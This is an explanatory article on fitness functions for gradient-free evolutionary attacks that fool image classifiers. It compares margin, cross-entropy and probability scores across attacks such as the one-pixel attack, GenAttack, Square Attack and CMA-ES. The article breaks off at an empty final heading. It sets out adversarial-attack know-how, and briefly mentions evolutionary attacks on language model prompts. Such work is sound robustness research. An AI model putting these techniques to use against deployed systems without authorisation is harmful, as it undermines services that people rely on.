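# Fitness functions for evolutionary attacks on neural networks: scoring candidate perturbations without gradients

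## What does a fitness function do in an attack without gradients?

An evolutionary attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. The attacker tries a population of candidate changes on the network, uses a *fitness function* to turn each response into a score, and breeds new candidates from those with the better scores. These scores are the search's only guide because the attacker cannot look inside the network and so has no gradient, the list of rates at which the output would change with each pixel.

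*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported the surprising finding that an imperceptible perturbation of a test image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily, and named the resulting inputs "adversarial examples". The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses, is a photograph of a panda whose adversarial version looks the same to a person but gets a different label from the network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case", so an attacker has to search for them.

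One reason to search for adversarial perturbations is to measure how robust a network is. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) distinguish two ways of doing so. One is to try to prove that no perturbation below a certain size will fool the network, which is sound but difficult. The other is to attack the network and record the smallest perturbation that works, which gives an upper bound on its robustness, but the bound is useless if the attack is weak. For example, defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image. An evolutionary attack with a bad fitness function can likewise make a fragile network look robust.

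### Outputs, budgets and access

A classifier turns an image into one raw number per class, the *logits*. A final step, the *softmax*, converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the label is the class with the largest probability. If the classes panda, bear and dog have logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. An attacker can recover these differences, up to rounding, because log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ.

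In this example panda is the *true class* and bear, the most probable wrong label, is the *runner-up class*. The *margin* is the true class's score minus the runner-up's, here 0.750 in probabilities and 2 in logits. An *untargeted attack* succeeds with any wrong label, so the margin only has to fall below zero. In a *targeted attack* the model must output one particular wrong label, the *target class*. If that is dog, the attack is harder because dog starts further behind panda than bear does. Carlini and Wagner regard the untargeted attack as a substitute that takes less computation but is often less accurate than running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

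The *perturbation budget* is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how one measures size. Three measures dominate:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ from the original.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

These distance measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Take a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness running from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white gives an L0 of 1, an L2 of 1 and an L-infinity of 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 of 784 and an L2 of 2.8, but an L-infinity of only 0.1. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, and leave the search for a better one to others.

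The information the network returns to the attacker matters just as much. A *query* is one evaluation of the attacked network on one input. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) treats the number of queries as a main measure of an attack's efficiency. With *score access*, each query returns the probabilities (or, from an object detector, the confidences), but not the weights or gradients. With *label-only access*, it returns only the final decision. Some services fall in between and return scores for only the top few classes.

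### One generation of the search

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general loop. Applied to the panda, with score access and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, it runs as follows.

1. The attacker creates a population of *candidates*, say twenty copies of the photograph, each with different random noise of at most 0.05 per value.
2. Each candidate goes to the network, at a cost of one query, and a set of probabilities comes back.
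3. The fitness function reduces each set to one number. For an untargeted attack a simple choice is one minus the panda probability, so that higher is better. If some candidate already has a wrong label, the attack is over.
4. Selection picks parents, with a preference for the fitter candidates.
5. Recombination, or crossover, makes a child from two parents, for instance by taking each pixel at random from one or the other.
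6. Mutation adds fresh noise to some of the child's pixels, and a clipping step pulls back any value that has strayed outside the budget.
7. The children go through steps 2 and 3 in their turn, and a second round of selection decides which of the old and new candidates form the next population.

Then the loop returns to step 4. It uses fitness to choose both parents and survivors. The other operations (adding noise, mixing and clipping) don't use the network. If the scores in step 3 don't separate promising candidates from hopeless ones, the attacker can't tell which to keep, however well the other steps are designed.

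Families of evolutionary algorithms differ mainly in how they use the fitness score. In a *genetic algorithm*, fitter candidates become parents more often, and the best one usually passes into the next generation unchanged. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm to attack image classifiers.

*Differential evolution* builds a new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two members of the population to a third. It compares the new candidate only with its parent, and replaces the parent only if the new candidate scores better. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) uses this method with 400 candidates and at most 100 generations, or up to about 40,000 queries per attack.

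An *evolution strategy* such as CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation) draws each generation from a bell-shaped distribution over possible perturbations. Hansen (2016) explains in *The CMA Evolution Strategy* that the algorithm ranks the sample by score, moves the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best candidates, and adapts its width and shape to successful steps. The matrix that stores the shape grows quickly with image size. It would have about 72 billion entries for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, which is a good reason to search over a compressed perturbation, as one CMA-ES attack in Dong and colleagues' comparison does.

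CMA-ES is *rank-based*, meaning that it uses only the order of the scores, so an attacker could replace every score with its logarithm without changing the search. The same is true of differential evolution when it compares a child with its parent. Some genetic algorithms are *value-based*, meaning that a candidate far ahead of the rest gets more offspring than one narrowly ahead, so the scale of the scores matters as well as their order.

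### Why the goal makes a poor score

A fitness function that scores 1 if the network's label is wrong and 0 if it is right is nearly useless, because it can't rank candidates that haven't yet fooled the network. Suppose one candidate moves the three logits from 5, 3 and 1 to 4.6, 3.2 and 1, and another moves them to 5.1, 2.9 and 1. The panda probability falls to 0.785 for the first and rises to 0.887 for the second, so the first is the better candidate. But both score 0, because the network still labels both panda. In a typical first generation every candidate would score 0, so selection would pick among them at random and the evolutionary attack would amount to guessing. If one random perturbation in a million fools the network, guessing takes about a million queries.

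Carlini and Wagner met the same obstacle in attacks that do use gradients. They note that the condition "the network assigns the target label" is too non-linear for existing optimisers to handle directly, so they replaced it with a function that varies smoothly and is zero or less exactly when the condition holds. They tried seven such functions, and the worst produced perturbations three times as large as the best. Their optimiser was gradient descent, so the ranking may not carry over to a population-based search, but the choice of function surely matters there too.

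A good substitute should reward partial progress during the search and agree with the goal at the end, so that the best-scoring candidate is a success. The margin agrees with the goal because it drops below zero exactly when the label changes. The true class's probability agrees with it only loosely. For example, if the true class is panda and its probability is 0.4, the attack has succeeded if bear has 0.5, but it has failed if the remaining 0.6 is spread thinly over many classes.

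### Landscapes and plateaus

A *fitness landscape*, a concept from evolutionary biology, helps describe partial progress. It consists of all possible candidates, each with its fitness as a height, and a rule for which candidates are neighbours. In an attack, a candidate's natural neighbours are those that one mutation can reach. The landscape therefore depends on how the attacker mutates candidates as well as on the fitness function. An attacker who mutates one pixel at a time and an attacker who adds noise to the whole image face different landscapes, even if they score every image identically.

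Selection moves the population toward higher fitness when neighbouring candidates differ in fitness. On a *plateau*, neighbouring candidates all have the same fitness, so selection can't favour one over another. The yes-or-no score is the extreme case. Fitness is 0 everywhere except in a few regions where it is 1, and there are no intermediate values to lead the search to those regions.

A graded score improves on this but doesn't guarantee a usable slope everywhere. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from original images to their adversarial versions and found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly along it. The class's probability must therefore follow an S-shaped curve that is very flat at the start. For one of their objective functions, the average gradient was about one millionth (2⁻²⁰) at the original image and one half at the adversarial one. The scores still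 differ in the flat region, but the differences are smallest where the search begins, and a service that rounds its probabilities to a few decimals could erase them.

### Scoring candidates and estimating gradients

There is another way to spend queries, which is to reconstruct the missing gradient and then follow it. The best-known example is ZOO (zeroth order optimization), an attack from 2017 that Bhambri and colleagues describe. For each input value i it nudges the image x by a small step h in either direction and takes the difference in an objective f:

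gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ stands for a unit change in that value alone. This costs two queries per value. Alzantot and colleagues work out the bill for Inception-v3, a classifier that takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels: 536,406 queries for a single complete gradient. ZOO avoids most of the expense by estimating the slope for randomly chosen values, at two queries a time, though it may then need a great many steps.

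Gradient-estimation and evolutionary attacks both need a graded objective, and can even share one, but they use queries differently. In gradient estimation, the attacker queries images to measure the slope and then discards them. In an evolutionary attack, each queried image is a candidate that might itself succeed, and its score is used only to compare it with other candidates. Candidates can also be far apart, whereas a finite difference compares two nearby images and is zero where the objective is flat. Alzantot and colleagues add that many gradient-estimation attacks do not apply directly when a defender puts a non-differentiable step, such as JPEG compression, in front of the network.

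The line between evolutionary attacks and gradient-estimation attacks is not sharp. Natural evolution strategies, which other researchers turned into an attack in 2018, sample random perturbations around the current image much as CMA-ES does, but use the scores to estimate a gradient for an ordinary gradient step. Alzantot and colleagues class that attack with the gradient estimators, which seems right because it keeps no candidates to breed from.

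### From scores to labels, 2014 to 2026

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used evolution to produce unrecognisable images that a network assigned to a chosen class with high confidence. These images did not have to stay close to an original. Three years later, Su and colleagues attacked real photographs under a very strict limit on changes to the image, and Alzantot and colleagues followed with targeted attacks by genetic algorithm. A 2026 survey by Dong and colleagues traces the later work. In 2019, a genetic algorithm called POBA-GA balanced the size of the perturbation against the success of the attack, and another group applied CMA-ES to the high-dimensional space of whole images. SparseEvo in 2022 and EvoIBA in 2024 needed only the predicted label. Dong and colleagues see a shift towards attacks that use fewer queries and need less feedback,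 and they also cover evolutionary attacks on text, speech, malware detection and language model prompts. They warn that an attack's success depends on the representation of candidates, the quality of the feedback and the query budget, as well as on the fitness function and the algorithm, and that existing studies often change several of these at once. A published success rate alone is therefore seldom enough to work out how much the fitness function contributed.

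## How is a candidate scored from a classifier's probabilities?

A classifier with a thousand classes returns a thousand probabilities for each query, and the fitness function has to reduce them to one number. Most scores directly use only one or two of these probabilities, and which ones they use determines what selection can favor. In the formulas below, y is the true class, t is the target class, r is the runner-up, p(y) is the probability of class y, and z(y) is its logit.

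### The probability of a single class

The simplest score for an untargeted attack is the true-class probability, p(y), which the attacker minimises. Any drop in p(y) improves a candidate's score, no matter which wrong classes gain probability. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead maximises the target-class probability, p(t), and the score ignores which other classes lose probability.

Many attacks use *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of a label's probability. Training usually minimises it for the correct label y. An untargeted attack instead maximises −log p(y), while a targeted attack minimises −log p(t) for the target label t. Cross-entropy ranks candidates exactly as the plain probability does, so the logarithm makes no difference under rank-based selection. GenAttack's log-odds score also gives the same ranking. *Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) reuses that score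 to evolve transparent shapes laid over an image.

A single probability becomes a less reliable sign of success as the number of classes grows. With K classes, an untargeted attack has certainly failed if p(y) is above 1/2, and has certainly succeeded if p(y) is below 1/K, because some other class must then have a higher probability. Between those values, it may have succeeded or failed. This uncertain range runs from 0.5 down to 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour images in ten classes, and from 0.5 down to 0.001 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The range is the same for targeted attacks, but success is certain when p(t) is above 1/2 and failure is certain when it is below 1/K.

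### The margin

The margin removes this doubt, since its sign alone shows whether the label has changed. An untargeted attacker can minimise either of two versions:

probability margin = p(y) − p(r)

logit margin = z(y) − z(r) = log p(y) − log p(r)

Suppose a classifier with seven classes still labels two candidates correctly. For candidate A, it returns 0.40 for the true class and 0.10 for each of the six others. For candidate B, it returns 0.45 for the true class, 0.44 for the runner-up and 0.11 in total for the remaining five. Candidate A is better on true-class probability (0.40 against 0.45), but B is far better on the probability margin (0.01 against 0.30).

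The margin is the better guide here because B is nearly misclassified. If a mutation raises only the runner-up's logit, by 0.1, B's label changes. The same change in A raises the probability of one wrong class from 0.10 to about 0.11, which doesn't change the label. An attacker who selects on true-class probability would still rank A ahead of B and might discard B.

The probability margin and the logit margin usually agree on which candidate is better, but they can disagree. Suppose candidate C has probabilities of 0.62 for the true class, 0.31 for the runner-up and 0.07 for the rest. Its probability margin is 0.31, slightly worse than A's 0.30. Its logit margin is 0.69, half of A's 1.39, because C's true class is twice as probable as its runner-up, while A's is four times as probable. Carlini and Wagner observed that logits change nearly linearly, which suggests that the logit margin better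 measures the distance left to an error and that C is closer to one than A.

Some attacks score a candidate by the largest probability minus the second largest, whichever classes those are. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual loss this way. This gap equals the probability margin as long as the label is correct. Once the label is wrong, the gap measures the wrong label's lead, so minimising it further would push the candidate back towards the correct label. This does no harm if the attack stops at the first error, but an attack that continues, for example to find a smaller perturbation, needs to keep the true class fixed in the formula.

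### Rewarding uncertainty

Another family of scores rewards general confusion. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, compare two of them. Their candidates are inputs to a generative network, which draws a new image of a requested class, so the attack has no original photograph to stay close to. Here y is the requested class, and p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest probabilities:

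f₁ = 1 − p₁

f₂ = (1 − |p₁ − p₂|) + (1 − p(y))

The attacker maximises both f₁ and f₂. While the classifier is right, f₁ equals one minus the true-class probability, so it does not depend on the runner-up's probability. Once the classifier is wrong, f₁ has another flaw, because a confident wrong answer scores close to 0, just like a confident right one. f₂ sums a reward for a near-tie and a reward for a low p(y), which separates those two cases. A fully confident right answer scores 0 and a fully confident wrong one scores 1. But a candidate that is still classified correctly, with 0.51 for the true class and 0.49 for the runner-up, scores 1.47, which is higher than either.

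That order makes more sense given that Nesmachnow and Toutouh's definition of an attack includes images whose top two classes have nearly equal probabilities. On handwritten digits, 35% of the images generated with f₂ counted as attacks, against 24% with f₁. On CIFAR-10 objects, their best success rate was 75%. These percentages aren't comparable with those of attacks that perturb a given image. Neither formula measures whether a person could still read the digit, and a smudge halfway between a 4 and a 9 would score very well.

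The table applies all these scores to candidates A and B.

| Score | Formula | Attacker wants it | A | B | Better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-class probability | p(y) | low | 0.40 | 0.45 | A |
| Cross-entropy, true class | −log p(y) | high | 0.92 | 0.80 | A |
| Probability margin | p(y) − p(r) | low | 0.30 | 0.01 | B |
| Logit margin | log p(y) − log p(r) | low | 1.39 | 0.02 | B |
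| Uncertainty, f₁ | 1 − p₁ | high | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| Uncertainty, f₂ | (1 − \|p₁ − p₂\|) + (1 − p(y)) | high | 1.30 | 1.54 | B |
| Target-class probability, target is B's runner-up | p(t) | high | 0.10 | 0.44 | B |
| Target-class probability, target is another wrong class | p(t) | high | 0.10 | 0.022 | A |

The last two rows show why true-class scores and uncertainty scores don't suit targeted attacks. B is an excellent candidate for one target and a poor one for the other five, but a score that leaves out the target gives B the same value for all six.

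### The margin in targeted attacks

For a targeted attack, the margin is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It falls below zero exactly when the network outputs the target label. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a random search that keeps a single candidate, changes one square patch at a time and accepts a change only if the score improves. It uses the logit margin for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues found that the margin wasted queries, particularly on ImageNet, and replaced it with cross-entropy on the target class.

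Their explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, is that the strongest rival keeps changing, so that successive improvements tend to cancel out. A small example shows how this could happen. Let the logits be 5 for panda, 4.9 for bear and 1 for the target, dog. The targeted margin is 4. One change lowers panda to 4 and nudges bear up to 4.95, so the margin improves slightly, to 3.95. The next change lowers bear to 4.9 but lets panda climb back to 4.9. The margin improves again, to 3.9, and the search accepts the change, although it has undone nearly all the progress on panda. Cross-entropy on dog starts at 4.65, drops to 4.29 after the first change and would rise to 4.60 after the second, which the search would therefore reject. All the logits enter the cross-entropy:

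−log p(t) = −z(t) + log Σᵢ exp(z(i))

A change of rival class matters less in an untargeted attack because any wrong class will do. If a new runner-up overtakes the old one, the attack has found a more promising wrong class. Andriushchenko and colleagues give no figures for the targeted comparison, but others have also adopted the margin for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones.

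### The one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack of 2017 scored candidates by both single-class probabilities, one for each of its main datasets. Each candidate is five numbers: the two coordinates of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. The colour may change by any amount, since the budget limits only the number of pixels. The first generation has 400 candidates, with uniformly random positions and colours drawn from a bell curve centred on mid-grey. Differential evolution then uses a scale factor of 0.5 and no crossover.

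On CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues used the target-class probability as the fitness. They ran nine searches on each image, one for every wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if at least one search reached its target. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes per image, far too many for that procedure, so they ran one search per image with the true-class probability as the fitness. They stopped the search early if that probability fell below 5%, and then checked whether another class had the highest probability.

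The main CIFAR-10 experiment used 500 images for each of three networks. The images came from Kaggle's version of the test set, which contains rotated, blurred and otherwise altered copies. Between 17% and 23% of the targeted searches succeeded, and these gave an untargeted success on 64% to 73% of the images. On ImageNet, the success rate was 16.04% for 150 images on AlexNet.

The wrong labels on ImageNet also had an average confidence of only 22.91%, against 65% to 79% on the Kaggle images. Su and colleagues attribute this to the fitness function, which rewarded lowering the true class's probability but not raising that of any particular wrong class, and they expect other functions to give different results. This explanation is plausible, and it describes the difference between A and B. Their description of the remaining probabilities as almost uniform is too strong, since an equal share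 among a thousand classes would be 0.1%. The two experiments also differed in more than the fitness function. The ImageNet images had about 50 times as many pixels to search with the same number of queries, and 100 times as many classes over which the lost probability could spread.

Su and colleagues came closer to comparing the two scores on the original CIFAR-10 test set, where they used only images the networks classified correctly.

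| Images | Fitness and procedure | All convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | target class, nine searches per image | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | target class, nine searches per image | 22.67% | 32.00% | 30.33% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | true class, one search per image | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

The last two rows are nearly equal. The largest gap, 3.2 percentage points, is about what chance would produce, because the targeted searches covered 300 images and the true-class searches a different sample of 500. The search effort also differed. Su and colleagues seem to have cut the targeted searches to 300 candidates and 50 generations to save time. If so, the nine targeted searches could use up to 135,000 queries per image and the single true-class search up to 40,000. On ten classes, the true-class search found about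 as many errors with a lower query limit, but we can't tell how much of that was due to the score.

The confidence figures from the same experiment don't fit well with Su and colleagues' explanation for ImageNet. The true-class search ended with an average confidence of 54% to 60% in the wrong label, slightly above the 49% to 54% of the targeted searches. One reason may be that a targeted search could stop as soon as its target passed 50%. Still, lowering only the true class's probability doesn't always lead to low confidence in the wrong label, and the number of classes probably matters a good deal.

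Later work on one-pixel attacks has mostly varied the search method. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists success rates from 24% to 82.8% for versions that use CMA-ES on small images. It also describes RISOPA, a hybrid that adds gradient hints to the evolutionary search, as 57 times faster than differential evolution with comparable success. Search methods differ so much that it is risky to judge a score by the success rate of an attack that uses it.

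### Cross-entropy with three evolution strategies

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) shows how large the effect of the search method can be when the score stays the same. It compares three algorithms, all scored by cross-entropy on the true class for untargeted attacks and on the target class for targeted ones. The (1+1)-ES keeps one candidate and replaces it when a mutated copy scores better. Natural evolution strategies (NES), the gradient estimator, runs without a real population. CMA-ES has a population of 25.

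All three searched for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, which Qiu and colleagues enlarged to 224 by 224 by repeating each value in a block. This leaves 3,072 numbers to evolve, few enough to keep the covariance matrix of CMA-ES manageable. The main experiment used an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The success rates against the ResNet-50 classifier were as follows.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
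|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, budget 0.05 | 70.68% | 89.83% | 99.87% |
| Untargeted, budget 0.01 | 22.13% | 35.70% | 83.53% |
| Targeted | 6.22% | 4.24% | 77.09% |

In the targeted attack, success rates were 4% and 77% with the same fitness function. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the population helps CMA-ES explore, but say this needs further study. CMA-ES also adapts the shape of its search distribution, which the (1+1)-ES does not, so the experiment can't isolate the population's contribution.

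The query counts in these runs show that easy attacks are a poor test of a fitness function. Against the older network VGG-16, with a budget of 0.05, the median attack succeeded after three queries under all three algorithms, before CMA-ES had finished evaluating its first generation of 25. Random noise was therefore enough for half the images, and any fitness function would have done as well. The choice of fitness function can matter only when the attack is hard enough to need guidance, as with a tight budget, a particular target or a more robust network.

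### Class drift

Tariolle and Yger (2026) compare cross-entropy and the margin much more cleanly in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. They argue that attacks which only lower the true class's probability suffer from "class drift", in which the freed probability moves to one wrong class and then to another, wasting the queries used on a class that the search later abandons. In the earlier example, the search produces many candidates like A, and its score does not favor one like B.

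To test this, they ran Square Attack on ResNet-50 twice, changing only the score and allowing up to 15,000 iterations per image. The attack succeeded on 85.0% of the images with cross-entropy on the true class and on 98.7% with the logit margin. The average number of iterations fell from 2,601 to 1,453, but the medians were close, at 335 and 366. The margin therefore made little difference on a typical image and helped mainly on the hard ones, where the cross-entropy search ran out of iterations.

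Tariolle and Yger's remedy keeps the single-class score but changes the class. The attack lowers the true class's probability for a few iterations, then picks the leading wrong class and raises its probability until the label changes. This raised the success rate with cross-entropy to 98.0%, almost level with the margin, but did not improve attacks that already used the margin. The choice of class was crucial. In a separate test on ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded 53% of the time with a random target and 81% with no target. Tariolle and Yger recommend their method for attacks that can't use the margin because they lack the logits. Fewer attacks need it than they suggest, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits.

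Tariolle and Yger's results apply to a random search with one candidate on a thousand classes. On the four other standard networks they tested, Square Attack with cross-entropy already succeeded on every image, so a better score could not raise the success rate. They expect less drift when there are fewer classes, which would fit the near-equal rates of the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. A population might reduce drift by keeping candidates that lean towards different wrong classes, or it might increase drift, because crossover between two such candidates may produce a child that leans towards neither class.

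### Scores in attacks of 2025 and 2026

The margin is now the usual choice for untargeted attacks with score access. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers, describes minimising it as typical of such attacks, and Javeri and colleagues call their top-two gap widely used. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, use the logit margin for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones, as Square Attack does. Their method moves a population towards an average of its members that gives more weight to those with better scores. In untargeted attacks on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, it needed an average of 417 queries per success, against 1,388 for NES with the same margin.

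Single-class scores are still common, sometimes with extra terms. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) compares evolutionary algorithms, including four versions of differential evolution, using a score that combines cross-entropy on the true class with a penalty on the size of the perturbation. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain probabilities, p(y) for untargeted attacks and p(t) for targeted ones, in a greedy search that paints thin rectangles on an image and then tries to replace them one by one.

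With a nominal 2% of the image covered and a limit of 10,000 queries, STROKE changed the label of 98.4% of images on ResNet-50, so a score that ignores the runner-up class can still work very well when the search space suits the network. Its targeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded 43.0% of the time, compared with 57.8% for IMPACT, which evolves irregular patches. On VGG-16, STROKE succeeded 80.0% of the time and IMPACT 35.4%. The two attacks paint different shapes and search differently, so these results don't show whether the plain target-class probability is a good score.

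## Does the size of a score difference matter, or only the order?

A rank-based algorithm runs identically whether it scores candidates by a class's probability, cross-entropy or log-odds, because all three put the candidates in the same order. GenAttack's selection uses the score values themselves, so changing the formula can change its whole search.

### Different formulas, same order

GenAttack, the targeted genetic algorithm of 2018, scores a candidate by

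F = log p(t) − log Σ p(c), summed over every class c other than t

The second term seems to add information about the other classes. But probabilities sum to one, so the other classes together always have 1 − p(t), and the score is simply the log-odds of the target class:

F = log [ p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ]

The slope of F with respect to p(t) is 1 / [p(t)(1 − p(t))], which is positive for every probability between 0 and 1. F therefore rises whenever p(t) rises, so ranking candidates by either score gives the same order. A transformation that always rises with the original score is *strictly monotone*, and the logarithm of a probability is another example.

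A third version appears in Huawei's toolkit for testing models. *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019) reimplements GenAttack but subtracts the other classes' total without taking logarithms. For probabilities, this gives p(t) − (1 − p(t)) = 2p(t) − 1, which again ranks candidates in the same order.

Replacing the sum of the other classes' probabilities with the largest of them does change the order. Suppose one candidate gives the target class 0.30 and its strongest rival 0.60, while a second gives the target 0.25 and its strongest rival 0.30. With the sum, the scores are the log-odds, −0.85 and −1.10, so the first candidate ranks higher. With only the largest rival, the scores are −0.69 and −0.18, so the second ranks higher. An early version of the GenAttack paper printed the formula with the largest class. In the final version, Alzantot and colleagues use the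 sum, although their formula for randomised defences still has the largest class.

The largest-rival score is the targeted logit margin with its sign reversed. Unlike the margin's sign, the sign of the log-odds doesn't show whether the target class scores highest, so GenAttack has to check the label separately. The log-odds may still be the better choice, because they rank candidates in the same order as cross-entropy, which worked better than the margin in Square Attack's targeted runs.

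### Algorithms that use only the order

Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores does not affect differential evolution or CMA-ES, unless rounding makes two different scores equal. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) states this formally for a class of search algorithms and points out that a result for one function therefore holds for a whole class of functions.

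The one-pixel searches that used differential evolution with the target-class probability would have kept the same candidates with cross-entropy or log-odds, because differential evolution uses only the order of the scores. The (1+1)-ES and CMA-ES in the comparison by Qiu and colleagues also depend only on order, so using the plain target-class probability would not have changed their targeted success rates of 6% and 77%.

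The size of score differences can still matter through a stopping rule. Hansen recommends ending a CMA-ES run when the range of recent scores falls below a tolerance, with 10⁻¹² as a cautious first guess. For a one-pixel attack, which evolves five numbers, the default settings apply this test to the last 29 generations. If the target's probability climbs from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ over those generations, a run scored by probability would stop, because the range is below the tolerance. A run scored by the natural logarithm of that probability would continue, because its score has risen by 2.3.

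Some evolution strategies also depend on the size of score differences. The Hessian estimation evolution strategy (HE-ES), for example, uses the score values themselves to estimate the curvature of the landscape. *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020) shows that adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change the HE-ES search, but other monotone changes can. Replacing p(t) with 2p(t) − 1 would therefore leave the search the same, but replacing it with log p(t) would change it.

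### Choosing parents by softmax

GenAttack picks its parents at random, with probabilities that come from a softmax of the fitness values:

Pᵢ = exp(Fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ/T)

Here Fᵢ is the fitness of candidate i and T is the *temperature*. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and a low one concentrates it on the best candidate. Adding a constant to every fitness doesn't change the selection probabilities, because the constant cancels. Doubling every fitness has the same effect as halving the temperature.

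With log-odds as the fitness, each candidate's chance of selection is proportional to its odds, p(t)/(1 − p(t)), raised to the power 1/T. The command-line default in Alzantot and colleagues' released code is T = 0.1, so the odds are raised to the tenth power. Each row of the table gives the chance that a single draw picks each of three candidates as a parent, where the candidates give the target class probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%.

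| Fitness and temperature | 1% candidate | 2% candidate | 4% candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(t), T = 0.1 | 28.9% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| 2p(t) − 1, T = 0.3 (Huawei's default) | 30.4% | 32.5% | 37.1% |
| Log-odds, T = 1 | 14.0% | 28.3% | 57.7% |
| Log-odds, T = 0.3 | 0.8% | 8.4% | 90.8% |
| Log-odds, T = 0.1 | 0.00007% | 0.08% | 99.92% |
| log p(t), T = 0.1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The order is the same in every row, but selection ranges from almost random to almost fully greedy. In the greedy rows, the best candidate is nearly always both parents of a child. Crossover then has no effect, and the children are mutated copies of that candidate. GenAttack therefore behaves much like a (1+1)-ES that tries several mutants per generation. The population matters more when its members have similar scores. If two candidates differ by 0.05 in log-odds, the better one is only 1.65 times as likely to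 become a parent at T = 0.1.

One part of GenAttack does depend on order alone. The best candidate always passes into the next generation, however narrow its lead.

The next table sets out which changes of score can alter the search, leaving aside stopping rules and rounding.

| Change to the score | Differential evolution, CMA-ES | HE-ES | GenAttack's softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | no | no | no |
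| Multiply by a positive constant | no | no | yes |
| Take the logarithm of a probability | no | yes | yes |
| Replace the sum of the other classes by the largest | yes | yes | yes |

### The printed crossover rule

After selection, GenAttack builds a child by taking each value of the perturbation from one of two parents. The paper prints the probability of taking it from the first parent as

p = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

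This rule makes sense for positive fitness values, but log-odds are negative whenever p(t) is below 1/2. If the parents have log-odds of −2 and −8, the first is far better, yet the formula gives it a weight of only −2/−10 = 0.2, so the child would take four fifths of its values from the worse parent. With log-odds of +1 and −3, the formula gives 1/(−2) = −0.5, which is not a valid probability.

That second case could not arise during a search, because log-odds of +1 mean a target probability of 0.73, and GenAttack would already have succeeded and stopped. The first case is the normal one, because the log-odds are negative (or zero, in a tie) until the attack succeeds. The printed rule favours the worse parent whenever the two values are negative and unequal.

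The released code does something else. It uses the parents' selection probabilities in place of their fitness values:

p = P₁ / (P₁ + P₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(F₁ − F₂)/T))

This always lies between 0 and 1 and favours the better parent. For log-odds of −2 and −8, it gives the better parent a weight of 0.998 at T = 1 and practically 1 at T = 0.1. Huawei follows the same rule. In the paper's text, the choice also follows the selection probabilities, so the printed formula is probably a notation error, not a flaw in the attack.

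However, we can't tell from the code exactly which settings produced the published results. Alzantot and colleagues report a population of six for their experiments on small images, but the commands Alzantot published with the code use four, and some of the mutation settings also differ. Anyone who reimplements the attack from the printed formula alone would get a search in which crossover works against selection.

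### Was the log-odds score more efficient?

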